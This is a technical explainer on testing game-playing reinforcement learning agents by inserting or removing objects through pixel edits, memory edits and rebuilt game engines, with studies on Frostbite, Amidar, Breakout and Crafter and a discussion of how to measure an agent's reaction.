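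The masks show where the crabs and floes are, which is enough to tell which objects are safe to be near. The agents would have had to work out for themselves whether a chain of floes reaches the shore, and there is little sign that they did.

### How much the Frostbite values prove

In the first experiment, the researchers wrote the alien into the mask for fish or for crabs, so the input already contained the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents with masks can judge an unknown creature correctly.

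Another part of the study confirms that the agents relied on the masks. When Davidson and Lake blanked one mask at a time, the scores of the trained Pixels+Objects agents fell about as much as those of the Objects agents, although the missing object was still visible in the grey frames. Davidson and Lake also say that the alien's pixels seemed to have little effect. The experiment shows that these agents could apply what they had learned about labelled fish to an unusual number of them in unusual places. This generalisation is useful, but it isn't recognition of a new object from its appearance.

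The Grouped agents had a single mask that showed where the moving things were but not which kind each one was. They differed significantly from the Pixels+Objects agents in the same two scenes as the Pixels agents did, so the agents apparently needed objects to be labeled by kind as well as separated from the background.

The Pixels agents are the closest to an ordinary game agent, but their result is harder to interpret. They received no masks, so the good and bad aliens should have been the same test for them. That leaves three distinct cases in which their value estimates fell (fish, crabs and aliens). This could be because the agents were averse to animals of any kind or to crowded screens, or because they gave low values to any unfamiliar picture, including one with editing errors. Inserting a neutral object in the same positions would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

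It is a little uncertain whether the fish should have raised the estimates at all. When Davidson and Lake blanked the mask for edible animals, the median score of the Objects agents went up. They suggest that fish distract agents from finishing levels, which earns more points in the end. If an agent is easily distracted, a screen full of fish might reduce its future score, and a lower value estimate would be correct. Testing this would require fish that the agent can eat.

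The choice of measure also matters, because a lower value estimate does not necessarily change what the agent does. Suppose that in the original scene, jumping up has an action value of 10 and waiting has 8, and that with crabs all around, these fall to 6 and 4. The value estimate drops by 4, but the agent still jumps up because that action still has the higher value. Davidson and Lake report values, not actions, for these scenes, so their results do not show whether an agent would have moved towards the fish or away from the crabs.

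The study tests ten agents in each condition, which is a strength, since many studies of this kind test one or two. But it uses only one starting scene for each experiment. The significance tests therefore show only that other agents with the same training would probably react similarly to the same picture, not that the reaction would hold in other pictures. Using fifty scenes would have taken little computing time, since each needs only a single pass through the network, though someone would have had to place the animals sensibly in each.

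On a later level of Frostbite, the background turns dark but the igloo looks the same as before. Finishing the igloo ends the level and earns a large reward. Yet in the study, the Pixels agents gave frames with a finished igloo on the dark background a much lower value than the Pixels+Objects agents did, even though they had seen such frames in training. If the background alone can keep an agent from recognizing an igloo, it could also keep it from recognizing an enemy. A tester who gets no reaction to a pasted sprite should try the same sprite on its usual background before concluding that the agent has no feature for it.

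More recent work also suggests that pixel agents are sensitive to such details. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) trained three standard kinds of pixel agent on ordinary Atari games for 40 million frames, then tested them on altered versions. One kind, C51, struggled in a version of Frostbite where the ice stands still. The paper attributes results like this to overfitting on visual features, but stopping the ice also changes how the game plays.

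### Painting an object out

The same technique works in reverse. Instead of adding an object, the tester covers one with background and checks what happens to the network's output. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2017), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this to make what they call object saliency maps. Their software finds the objects on the screen by sliding small reference pictures across it and looking for matches. It then paints over one object at a time in the background colour, runs the network again and calculates:

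$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the action value of the agent's chosen action $a$ in the original picture $s$, and $s_o$ is the picture without the object. Li and colleagues call an object "good" if $w$ is positive, meaning that the object was raising the agent's prediction of future reward, and "bad" if $w$ is negative. Unlike the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues, these maps assign the effect to a whole object and show whether that effect is positive or negative.

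In one Ms. Pac-Man scene, the agent moved left toward a ghost when the sensible move was to the right. Its map showed that the pellets on the left strongly influenced the choice and that the ghost had little influence. This plausibly explains the mistake, and the tester could check it by moving the ghost or the pellets.

Painting out an object is easiest on a plain background, but even there it can remove too much. If a ghost is covering a pellet, painting the ghost in the colour of the corridor removes both. The software also has to find the object first. Li and colleagues checked 100 frames from each of five games and found that the software missed between 4% and 12% of the objects but never marked one that wasn't there.

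Removing an object is also less useful than inserting one for telling whether an agent has learned a feature or memorised a response. Taking a ghost out of a familiar scene changes the scene, so an agent that had memorised the whole picture might react too. A reaction shows only that the agent's output depends on those pixels in that scene. To find out whether the agent responds to ghosts in general, the tester has to put one somewhere new.

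The maps also don't seem to make agents much easier to predict. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked which way it would turn next. Half saw object saliency maps for the last few frames and half saw ordinary screenshots. People with maps were right 58.0% of the time and people with screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. The maps did help in a few scenes where the agent's preferences differed from a human player's. In one, a cherry lay to the left, and 75% of the people with screenshots expected the agent to go for it. Most of those with maps correctly expected it to carry on down towards some pellets.

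Removing an object from a realistic picture is much harder, because the object leaves traces outside its own outline. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), testing driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. The researchers picked an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, and used software to track its outline through every frame and camera view, correcting the outlines by hand. To choose a removal method, they asked five people to rate the results of three candidates for realism, for how completely the object and its effects were gone, and for how well the rest of the scene was preserved. ObjectClear, which also removed shadows, reflections and glare, averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. The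 researchers then discarded any scene where traces of the object remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. After the removal, the models stopped mentioning the object, but the planned path didn't always match the new reasoning. In one example, a model's text switched from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while its path stayed about the same, which a test of the text alone would have missed. Human ratings are a sensible way to choose an editing method, but a network may still respond to flaws that no person would see.

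## Inserting an object through the game engine, and what that changes

To add an enemy that can hurt the player, the tester has to change the game's latent state through the engine and let the game draw the result. The enemy then moves and collides according to the game's rules.

The latent state is hard to access because the source code of the Atari games isn't public. Researchers either alter the console's memory while the original game runs or write their own version of the game.

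### Writing to the console's memory

The emulator gives access to an Atari game's working memory, which *ToyBox* (2018) reports as 1,024 bits, or 128 cells of eight bits each. These cells hold values such as the height of a paddle or the colour of a car. If a tester overwrites a cell, the game continues from the new value.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) altered 16 games this way in *HackAtari*. In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting all of them to 0 turns every car black. For other edits, the right cell is harder to find. Pong keeps the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but only cell 21 controls it. If a tester writes to cell 50, the game overwrites the new value at the next step. After any memory edit, the tester should run the game for a few steps and check that the object is still where it should be.

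Some edits need repeating at every step. HackAtari includes a "lazy enemy" version of Pong, in which the opponent's paddle stands still after returning the ball. At each step, the software compares the ball's position with its previous one. If the ball is heading towards the agent, the software writes the paddle's old height back into memory.

Memory edits are better at changing or removing objects than at adding them. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues point out that HackAtari mostly switches parts of a game off. It can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, because their positions aren't in memory. Similarly, a game with room in memory for five enemies usually can't draw a sixth. In the corridor test, the tester would have to move one of the five into the corridor, which also removes it from its old position, so the agent could be reacting to either change.

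### Rebuilding the game

A tester who writes the game can add whatever they like. Witty and colleagues built Intervenidar, a version of Amidar, for this purpose. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a tester can pause the game, export its state, edit it and resume. To add an enemy to Amidar, the tester adds an entry to a list. Their published example replaces all the existing enemies with five that chase the player on sight.

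They replaced the enemies instead of just moving them because Amidar's enemies travel in fixed loops, probably because the game reads their positions from a table with one entry per moment. If a tester moves such an enemy into the corridor, it jumps back to the next position in the table one step later. An enemy that picks its direction based on its current position continues from where the tester puts it. But it also moves differently from every enemy the agent trained with, so the unfamiliar movement could be the reason if the agent fails to avoid it.

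An edited game can also present the agent with an impossible task. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at 72 angles, five degrees apart, and found that their agent coped with most of them, including many it had probably never seen. It scored nothing when the ball started horizontally. No player could have done better, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever.

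Good Breakout players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and researchers had commonly credited agents with learning this trick. In another test, Tosch and colleagues checked this claim. For each brick in turn, they deleted all the others in its column, which left a tunnel one brick short of completion. An agent that builds tunnels on purpose should aim for that brick. Theirs cleared one central column very quickly and a few nearby bricks fairly quickly, but took about equally long over the rest. When they watched it play, it sent the ball to the same places whatever the layout. This is good evidence against deliberate tunnelling, though only for the one agent they tested.

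The main weakness of a rebuilt game is that it may differ from the original. To check how close their copies were, Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on both the copies and the originals. The scores were similar, and the algorithms ranked in roughly the same order. The Space Invaders scores weren't comparable, because Toybox had only the first level. The copies therefore seem to be about as hard to learn as the originals, but an agent trained on the original may still play the copy badly. Delfosse and colleagues say that small differences between simulators prevent agents from transferring directly, so a tester who uses a rebuilt game normally has to train the agent in it too.

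### Games rewritten for graphics processors

JAXtari makes that retraining fast by running thousands of copies of a game at once on the same graphics processor as the network. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents from pixels for 100 million steps in about 32 minutes per game on average, using one graphics processor.

The corridor test only works if no enemy ever entered the corridor during training, and testers can rarely be sure of this with an agent that someone else trained. If training is fast enough for testers to train the agent themselves, they can first program the game to keep enemies out of the corridor. They can also train ten agents instead of one to find out whether the result depends on the random seed.

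JAXtari has two ways of editing a game. An internal modification changes the rules or pictures before the game starts, and a post-step modification changes the latent state after each step. To put one enemy in the corridor, a tester could write it into the state once and let the usual rules control it from then on. If those rules would move the enemy away, the tester would have to rewrite its position at every step or change the rule that moves it to keep it there.

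Testers can also use new sprites. In one of the paper's examples, the coconuts that monkeys throw in Kangaroo become slightly larger fireballs. The modification replaces the picture and separately makes the object 16 pixels wide and 12 pixels high. If a tester changed only the picture, the fireball's size on the screen wouldn't match its size in the game.

Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on modified versions of 15 games, with three training seeds per game. Most modifications lowered the scores, and on several games, swapping the sprites lowered them even though the gameplay stayed the same. These agents had trained for only 10 million steps, so the results might differ with longer training.

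JAXtari doesn't reproduce the original games exactly, and small differences in timing or collisions may remain. It had no ready-made modifications for Amidar when the paper came out, so a tester would have to write their own. For copyright reasons, it also doesn't supply Atari's sprites. Users who don't have them can play with plain coloured rectangles, but a tester can't use an agent trained on rectangles to find out whether it recognises an enemy by its shape.

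### States that no one could play their way into

Engine-level edits can put an agent in situations that would never arise in play. Witty and colleagues sorted game states into three classes, using a small probability $\alpha$ as the cut-off:

- On-policy states are those the agent reaches with probability above $\alpha$ when it starts from the usual position and follows its own policy.
- Off-policy states are those the agent doesn't normally reach but could reach by playing differently.
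- Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no way of playing would reach.

A state is valid if the rules of the game determine what happens next. A state with an enemy in a corridor that enemies never enter is valid, but a screen of random pixels is not.

They say that an agent performs well in a class of states if two gaps are small throughout it:

$$|\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

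Here $\hat{v}(s)$ is the agent's value estimate in state $s$, $v_\pi(s)$ is the average return it goes on to earn, and $v^*(s)$ is the best return possible. The first condition requires the agent to predict its own return accurately, and the second requires it to play nearly as well as possible. For off-policy and unreachable states, they apply the conditions to the value of each action. Nobody knows the best possible return in Amidar, so they measured the total reward and the value error, $\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)$, which is positive when the agent overestimates its return.

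Their main agent was an improved version of DQN. To reach off-policy states, they let it take over in the middle of games begun by people or other agents, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions partway through its own game. For unreachable states, they made five kinds of edit before play began. Some added or removed an entity, and others changed a property of an existing one, such as its position. They also trained separate agents under each edit to see how well an agent could do with practice.

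| Edit to Amidar | Type of change | Reward of an agent trained under the edit, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one to four enemies | Entity removed | 14% |
| Shift one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | Property changed | 74% |
| Add one vertical stretch of track | Entity added | 94% |
| Fill in one to four stretches of track | Property changed | 77% |
| Start the player in a random free spot, away from enemies | Property changed | 90% |

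Four of the five edits evidently leave the game playable. The 14% is strange, since a game with fewer enemies should be easier, if anything. That training run may have gone badly, in which case its result is weak evidence of how hard the edited game is.

The normally trained agent did worst when it started in a random spot or with some track filled in. It mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it had covered a single stretch of track. Its value estimates were about right in the unedited game but always too high in off-policy states, and even further off in unreachable ones. The conditions with the largest errors also had the lowest rewards.

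Witty and colleagues also measured how far the activity in the network's last layer in each edited state was from its activity in training. The distance was greatest for the random starts and the filled track. This is consistent with the network having no useful representation of those scenes, but it doesn't show which part of the scene disrupted the network.

More varied training improved generalisation most. One agent took 50 random actions at the start of each training episode, so it learned from a wider range of positions. It earned almost twice as much reward as the standard agent under all five edits and in games that people had started. When an enemy was shifted, it did nearly as well as an agent trained with that edit. Making the network smaller helped somewhat, while training until the score stopped rising made generalisation slightly worse.

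The agent's very poor performance under harmless edits is strong evidence that it depended on details of its training scenes. The study provides weaker evidence about whether the agent recognised enemies, because none of the edits added an enemy to the board and total reward doesn't show whether the agent tried to avoid the enemies it met.

### Easier games and human players

Seven years later, Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari to run a much broader test. They trained six kinds of standard pixel agent, and several agents that receive information about objects, on the original games. They then tested the agents on about 30 altered versions of 17 games, with each agent playing 30 episodes per version.

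To test whether the altered games were really no harder, they recruited people online to play 15 of them. (The paper gives the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places.) Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The table shows scores for three of the pixel agents and for people, with the original game first and the altered one second.

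| Altered game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist, two police cars give chase | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Freeway, cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
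| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculated a performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

$M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score from random play, each in the modified or original game. A result of −100% means the player has lost its entire advantage over random play. On Frostbite, random play scores about 71 in the original game and 7.5 in the modified one, so the change is −96% for DQN and about +480% for humans.

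The human players all played the altered game last, after up to half an hour of practice, which may explain part of their improvement. They were also beginners with a lot of room to improve. But practice can't explain why the agents did so much worse.

Some of those collapses are easier to explain than others. In Kangaroo, an agent can earn points by punching monkeys, and the altered version has none. In the earlier *HackAtari* study, Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents scored nothing in this version even when they had trained on it. An agent that scores nothing there may only be showing that the algorithm never found the remaining points. The lazy-enemy version of Pong is a fairer test, because PPO agents that trained on it averaged 18 points, while those that trained on the original averaged −13. (What failures on altered games say about an agent's understanding is a matter of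 dispute.)

The Boxing result clearly comes from the picture, since only a colour changed. Agents that received masks of the objects, or a list of them, scored about the same with a red player as before. These agents still struggled with many changes to how a game played. In Bank Heist with the two police cars, every agent that received pictures or masks scored zero, and the best agent that received a list scored 108. This is the closest the study comes to adding enemies, but the altered game also gives a higher reward for robbing a bank.

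One version of Amidar, called "pig enemies", bears more directly on recognising objects. IMPALA's score barely changed, from 1,215 to 1,122, and PPO's rose from 1,052 to 1,313, but the score of i-DQN, another descendant of DQN, fell from 666 to 70. If, as the name suggests, only the enemies' appearance changed, PPO's result could mean either that it recognises enemies whatever they look like or that it has largely memorised a safe route. Amidar's enemies move in fixed loops, so a memorised route would still work with a new sprite. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by changing the sprite and shifting an enemy along its path in the same run.

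### The same picture gives the same first response

A pixel-level edit and an engine-level edit enter the loop at different points. Let $s_t$ be the latent state, $x_t$ the picture the game draws from it, $a_t$ the agent's action, and $T$ the rules that produce the next state. A tilde marks whatever the tester has changed:

$$\text{pixel-level:} \quad s_t \to x_t \to \tilde{x}_t \to a_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

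$$\text{engine-level:} \quad s_t \to \tilde{s}_t \to \tilde{x}_t \to a_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = T(\tilde{s}_t, a_t)$$

If a pixel edit and an engine edit produce the same $\tilde{x}_t$, the network receives the same input and must produce the same output. If the agent samples its actions, the probabilities will be the same, though the sampled actions may differ. The agent has no other information about whether the enemy is real, so an accurate pixel edit is as good as an engine edit for testing the agent's first response, and is often much less work.

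All the frames in the agent's input have to be consistent with one another, though, and an engine edit can break this consistency. If the tester pauses the game, adds an enemy and shows the agent the next frame, the enemy will be missing from the other three frames in the stack. To avoid this, the tester can go back to a state saved 16 screens earlier, add the enemy there and replay the agent's last four actions, so that all four stacked frames contain the enemy.

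Pasted sprites can differ from engine-drawn ones in other ways. Amidar's enemies flicker, for example, so an enemy pasted into every screen would look steadier than a real one. Adding an enemy through the engine could also make the other enemies flicker more. If both methods are available, the tester can make the same edit both ways, subtract one observation from the other, and correct the pasted version until the difference is zero.

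### Three steps with an enemy that can't be shot

Pasting an object into what the agent sees and adding it through the engine have different effects once the object should do something. In a shooting game, for example, an enemy might start two squares from the player and move one square closer at each step, with a shot landing before the next step. The tester can paste the enemy in or add it through the engine, and in a rebuilt game can also change the rules so that shots pass through it. In this example, the agent fires whenever it sees an enemy in front of it.

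| Step | Pasted enemy | Engine enemy that can't be shot | Ordinary engine enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two squares away; agent fires | Two squares away; agent fires | Two squares away; agent fires |
| 2 | One square away, unharmed; agent fires again | One square away, unharmed; agent fires again | Gone, and the agent has scored; it returns to its route |
| 3 | On the player's square; nothing happens | On the player's square; the player loses a life | Play continues |

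At step 1, the three versions are identical. At step 2, a reward and an empty square have replaced the ordinary enemy, so the agent is reacting to a different scene. The other two match until step 3, when one of them kills the player.

The fish that Mott and colleagues pasted into Seaquest was an enemy of the first kind. Their agent fired its second shot in response to a fish that had survived a hit, which never happens in the real game. That was sensible, but by then the test had become one of how the agent responds to an invulnerable fish. By step 3, a pasted enemy produces a picture even further from training, in which the player and an enemy overlap and the game continues.

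A tester who only needs to know which way the agent first turns at the junction can therefore use a pasted enemy. To measure anything that depends on the enemy's effects, such as whether the agent escapes or how many points it loses, the tester has to put the enemy in the engine. The same is true of Witty and colleagues' value error. If an agent lowers its value estimate because it sees a pasted enemy, and then plays on unharmed, the estimate will look too pessimistic even though it was reasonable given what the agent saw.

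An engine edit can change more of the game than the inserted object, as with the extra rewards in Bank Heist, whereas pasting an enemy into the picture leaves the rules and other objects unchanged. If the agent's first action differs between the two methods, the tester should check whether the pictures differ before looking for an explanation in the agent.

### Pasting an object into a learned simulator

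A third possibility is a simulator that computes the next picture from the previous ones, so that a pasted object can affect what happens next. *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, WHAM, which was trained at Microsoft on about 500,000 recorded sessions of the combat game *Bleeding Edge*. It predicts both the screen and the player's button presses. In one demonstration, a user adds a character to a frame, and the character appears in the frames the model generates afterwards. WHAM was built to help game designers try out ideas, and the demonstration doesn't test how a separately trained agent reacts. The simulator would be a weak substitute for an engine in such a test, because the pasted character behaves however the model predicts, with no fixed rules for when it moves or does damage. The largest version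 also generates each frame from only one second of play, so if the character left the screen for longer than that, the model's input would contain no trace of it.

### Crossing "visible" with "real"

With both kinds of edit available, a tester can vary separately whether the agent sees an enemy and whether the game contains one. None of the studies above does this in full, so the design that follows is reasoning from how the edits work, not an established method. It has four conditions:

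- Visible and real: the tester adds the enemy through the engine.
- Visible but not real: the tester pastes it into the picture.
- Real but not visible: the tester adds it through the engine and then paints it out of every frame.
- Neither: the tester leaves the enemy out altogether.

The design is most useful if the tester runs it both in the corridor, where no enemy ever appeared in training, and at a crossing where an enemy always passed at the same moment and the agent always waited for it. At the crossing, the tester removes the usual enemy from the game or the picture as each condition requires. The table shows what the agent would do first if it relied only on sight or only on memory.

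| Place and explanation | Neither | Visible, not real | Visible and real | Real, not visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: avoids enemies it sees | Goes left | Turns away | Turns away | Goes left |
| Corridor: has memorised the turn | Goes left | Goes left | Goes left | Goes left |
| Crossing: waits for enemies it sees | Crosses | Waits | Waits | Crosses |
| Crossing: has memorised when to wait | Waits | Waits | Waits | Waits |

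If the agent turns away in the corridor only when the enemy is visible, this suggests it is reacting to what it sees. If it waits at the crossing for an enemy that is neither visible nor present in the game, this suggests it memorised the crossing during training or is responding to some other cue that usually accompanies the enemy. An agent that carries a memory from frame to frame might instead wait because it saw the enemy a moment ago and is keeping track of it, so the tester should hide the enemy from the start of the episode.

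The agent sees only the picture, so whether the enemy is real can't affect its first action. If that action differs between a hidden real enemy and no enemy, something else in the picture must have changed. Painting over the enemy may have left a mark, or the other enemies may have moved to make room. Comparing the two cases therefore also checks the engine edit.

Whether an inserted enemy is real or only pasted into the agent's view starts to matter once the game continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent survives the next ten seconds in 90 of 100 runs when a real enemy is visible and in 50 when it is hidden. Seeing the enemy then raises survival by 40 percentage points. If the agent survives in about 50 runs either way, it isn't using what it sees to stay alive, even if its value estimate drops whenever an enemy appears. A pasted enemy can't hurt the agent, so it can be used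 to measure how much the agent loses by reacting to a false alarm. If the agent collects 30 pellets with nothing there and 22 with a pasted enemy, it has lost eight pellets by avoiding the enemy.

The Pong experiments already cover two of the four conditions. The opponent is real and visible in the ordinary game, and real but invisible in the version that hides it. The agents' poor play against the hidden opponent suggests that they relied on seeing its paddle, which was the wrong object to follow. A tester could go further by hiding the real paddle and pasting a false one at a different height. If the agent moved to the false paddle's height and missed the ball, that would be more direct evidence of what it was following than a low score is.

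## Measuring the agent's reaction

After inserting the object, the tester has to decide what to record. The measures that need the least compute compare the network's output with and without the object, which takes only two passes through the network. The measure that needs the most requires continuing the game many times. The measures don't always give the same result, so a tester who uses only one can miss a reaction or mistake something else for one.

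### Which action the agent picks, and how firmly

The simplest measure is whether the chosen action changes. In the corridor test, the agent goes left without the enemy and may go right with it. This measure comes closest to what the tester wants to know, but it is crude. If the enemy reduced a strong preference for going left to a slight one, the tester would record no change. If left and right were almost equally good, a tiny disturbance anywhere in the picture could flip the choice. Some changes also make no difference to the game, such as a switch from waiting to walking into a wall.

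Many agents output a probability for each action, so the tester can measure how far the whole distribution moves. A common measure is the total variation distance. If $p(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ without the object and $q(a)$ is its probability with the object, then:

$$TV(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The half is there because every shift would otherwise count twice, once where the probability leaves and once where it arrives. With four actions and invented numbers, the corridor might look like this:

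| Action | Without enemy | With enemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.35 |
| Up | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Down | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.20 |

The absolute values of the changes add up to 1.10, so the distance is half that, 0.55. The enemy has moved 55% of the probability from some actions to others.

The distance doesn't depend on which actions gained probability. It would still be 0.55 if "right" had stayed at 0.10 and "down" had risen to 0.60, even if "down" only pushes the player against a wall. The tester predicted that the agent would turn away from the left corridor, so the results should also include the drop in the probability of going left (0.50 here).

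DQN estimates a value for each action rather than a probability. A tester can convert these values to probabilities with a softmax, a formula that gives higher values larger shares, but the result depends on a temperature setting. If left has a value of 5.0 and right 4.8, a temperature of 1 gives left a probability of 0.55, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it 0.88. The agent never used either temperature to play, so it's better to report the gap between the two action values.

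Each of these measures covers a single decision, which on the Atari lasts about a fifteenth of a second. An agent that avoids enemies does not need to react to one that is still far away. A single measurement may therefore come too early to record any reaction, so it is better to measure at several points on the way to the junction.

### Why a change in value is hard to read

An inserted object can change the agent's value estimate before it changes the agent's action. But the estimate can also fall while the action stays the same, which was the problem with relying on the value estimates in Frostbite.

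An added object can also change the agent's action while barely changing its value estimate. Suppose that going left is worth 10 and going right 9.5. The tester adds an enemy on the left, and the value of going left falls to 4. The agent now goes right, but its value estimate, which is the higher of the two values, has fallen only from 10 to 9.5. A tester who looked only at this estimate would conclude that the enemy hardly mattered. In the corridor test, the action value of going left is the better measure of the enemy's effect.

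Agents that output probabilities often have a second output, the critic, which produces a value estimate. Training uses this estimate to evaluate the agent's actions, but the agent doesn't use it to choose them. An enemy can therefore change the value estimate without changing the policy, or the reverse.

The size of a change in value estimates is also hard to compare across agents or games, because the estimates have no common scale. A high estimate does not mean that the agent is playing well, as Witty and colleagues showed with an overconfident Amidar agent.

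Even the direction of a change in the agent's value estimate can mislead. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures, and earns one point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements. The value estimate generally went down when the researchers gave the agent wood, then a pickaxe, then stone and a better pickaxe, even though new tools should raise it by opening the way to more achievements.

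They think this is because each achievement gives points only once, so a full inventory suggests that the agent has already collected most of them. The agent has no memory, and its inventory is one of the few clues to how far the game has progressed. To check, they took one observation from early in each of 10,000 games and one from late in the same game, and swapped the inventories. The late inventory lowered the value estimate in both scenes in 89.1% of the pairs. A tester who only added a pickaxe and saw the estimate fall might have concluded that the agent had learned to assign pickaxes a negative value.

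### Ranking several versions of the same state

Naderi and colleagues get around some of these problems with what they call an expected ordering. They make several versions of one state, rank them by how valuable each should be to a player who knows the rules, and check whether the critic's estimates come out in that order. They repeat this over many states and report the share that match:

```
passed = 0
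for state in states:
    versions = make_edits(state)         # the same moment with different edits
    ranked = expected_order(versions)    # lowest expected value first
    values = [critic(v) for v in ranked]
    if every value is greater than the one before it:
        passed += 1

success_rate = passed / len(states)
```

The method needs no common scale, because it only compares values from the same critic at the same moment. In the corridor test, the tester could check whether the action value of going left is lowest with an enemy there, higher with nothing there and highest with a piece of fruit there. An agent with no preference would get all three in the right order about one time in six. An agent that avoids anything bright on the left would fail, because it would value going left less with the fruit there than with nothing there.

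An ordering is only as reliable as the tester's knowledge of the game, and it counts a difference of a thousandth of a point the same as a difference of a whole point. Requiring a minimum margin helps by excluding the smallest differences. Naderi and colleagues tried a very small margin of 0.00001 in their main experiment, and the success rate did not change.

### Crossing a diamond with a pickaxe

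That experiment tested whether the critic's estimate reflects the rule in Crafter that the player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took the moment just before the agent collected its first diamond in each game where it collected any. They made four versions of each moment, with both the diamond and the pickaxe, only the diamond, only the pickaxe, or neither, and changed nothing else. The version with both should have the highest value. They left out 21 states in which the agent had enough materials to make a new pickaxe at once, because losing the pickaxe would then matter little.

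The version with both had the highest of the four values in 3,330 of 3,483 states (95.61%). If the values had been in random order, it would have ranked highest in about 871 states, or one in four.

Random order is a weak baseline, though. A critic that adds one bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe, without connecting the two, would still give the version with both the highest value every time, as in the invented numbers below.

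| Version of the state | Critic adds two separate bonuses | Critic values the diamond only with the pickaxe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pickaxe only | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Diamond only | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Both | 2.9 | 2.7 |

To separate the two columns, the tester can calculate how much more the diamond adds when the agent has the pickaxe. With $D$ for the diamond, $P$ for the pickaxe and a bar for the absence of either:

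$$I = [V(D,P) - V(\bar{D},P)] - [V(D,\bar{P}) - V(\bar{D},\bar{P})]$$

This is 0 in the first column and 0.9 in the second. The inventory results make the first column less likely, since extra items usually lowered the estimate. But those results come from swapping whole inventories, not from adding an iron pickaxe when the agent is in front of a diamond. Calculating $I$ for each state would need no new measurements, because all four values are already there.

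The other orderings held less evenly:

| What should have the highest value | States | Held in | If the order were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with an iron pickaxe, among four versions | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe, among four versions | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant, compared with an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Nearby water when health and drink are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | at most 25% |
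| Nearby cow when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | at most 25% |

The plant result looks the best, but it had only two versions to put in order.

For water, Naderi and colleagues tested every combination of high or low health, a full or empty drink level, and water in view or replaced by grass. They measured how much the water added to the critic's estimate at each combination of health and drink level. The increase should have been positive and largest when both were low. When health was low, water added more for a thirsty agent than for one with a full drink level in 98.47% of states. Among thirsty agents, it added more at low health than at full health in 85.63% of states. The critic was therefore more reliable about thirst than about how health changes the need for water, a difference that the combined figure of 82.25% does not show.

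To remove a diamond, the researchers turned every diamond in view into stone, which keeps the square blocked. They point out that stone isn't a neutral replacement because the agent can mine it, so the experiment compares diamond with stone. The same applies to iron. Repeating the test with another replacement, such as grass, would show how much this matters, although grass would open a path.

The agent also receives symbols instead of pixels, so its observation already labels a square as "diamond". This makes the edit exact, with no blurred edges or shrunken sprites to worry about. It also means that the results don't tell us whether an agent could recognise a diamond by its appearance. (Whether they show that the critic contains a model of the game's world is a separate argument.)

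Finally, the orderings measure the critic, not the policy, so they don't show whether the agent would stop trying to mine a diamond if it lost its pickaxe. Recording the probability of the mining action in the same four versions would be an easy way to find out.

### Letting the game run on

In a rollout, the tester lets the agent keep playing from the edited state and records what happens. This is the only measure that shows whether an agent escapes an enemy, and it requires the enemy to exist in the game itself, not only in what the agent sees.

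More specific measurements are easier to interpret. In the corridor test, the tester could record whether the player enters the corridor in the next two seconds, how close it comes to the enemy, whether the enemy catches it and how many pellets it eats. Return combines all of these with everything that happens later. If two runs differ by one turn, the player and enemies are soon in different places, so a late death may have little to do with the inserted object. Return also depends on how hard the edited scene is, as with the Breakout ball that bounced from side to side forever.

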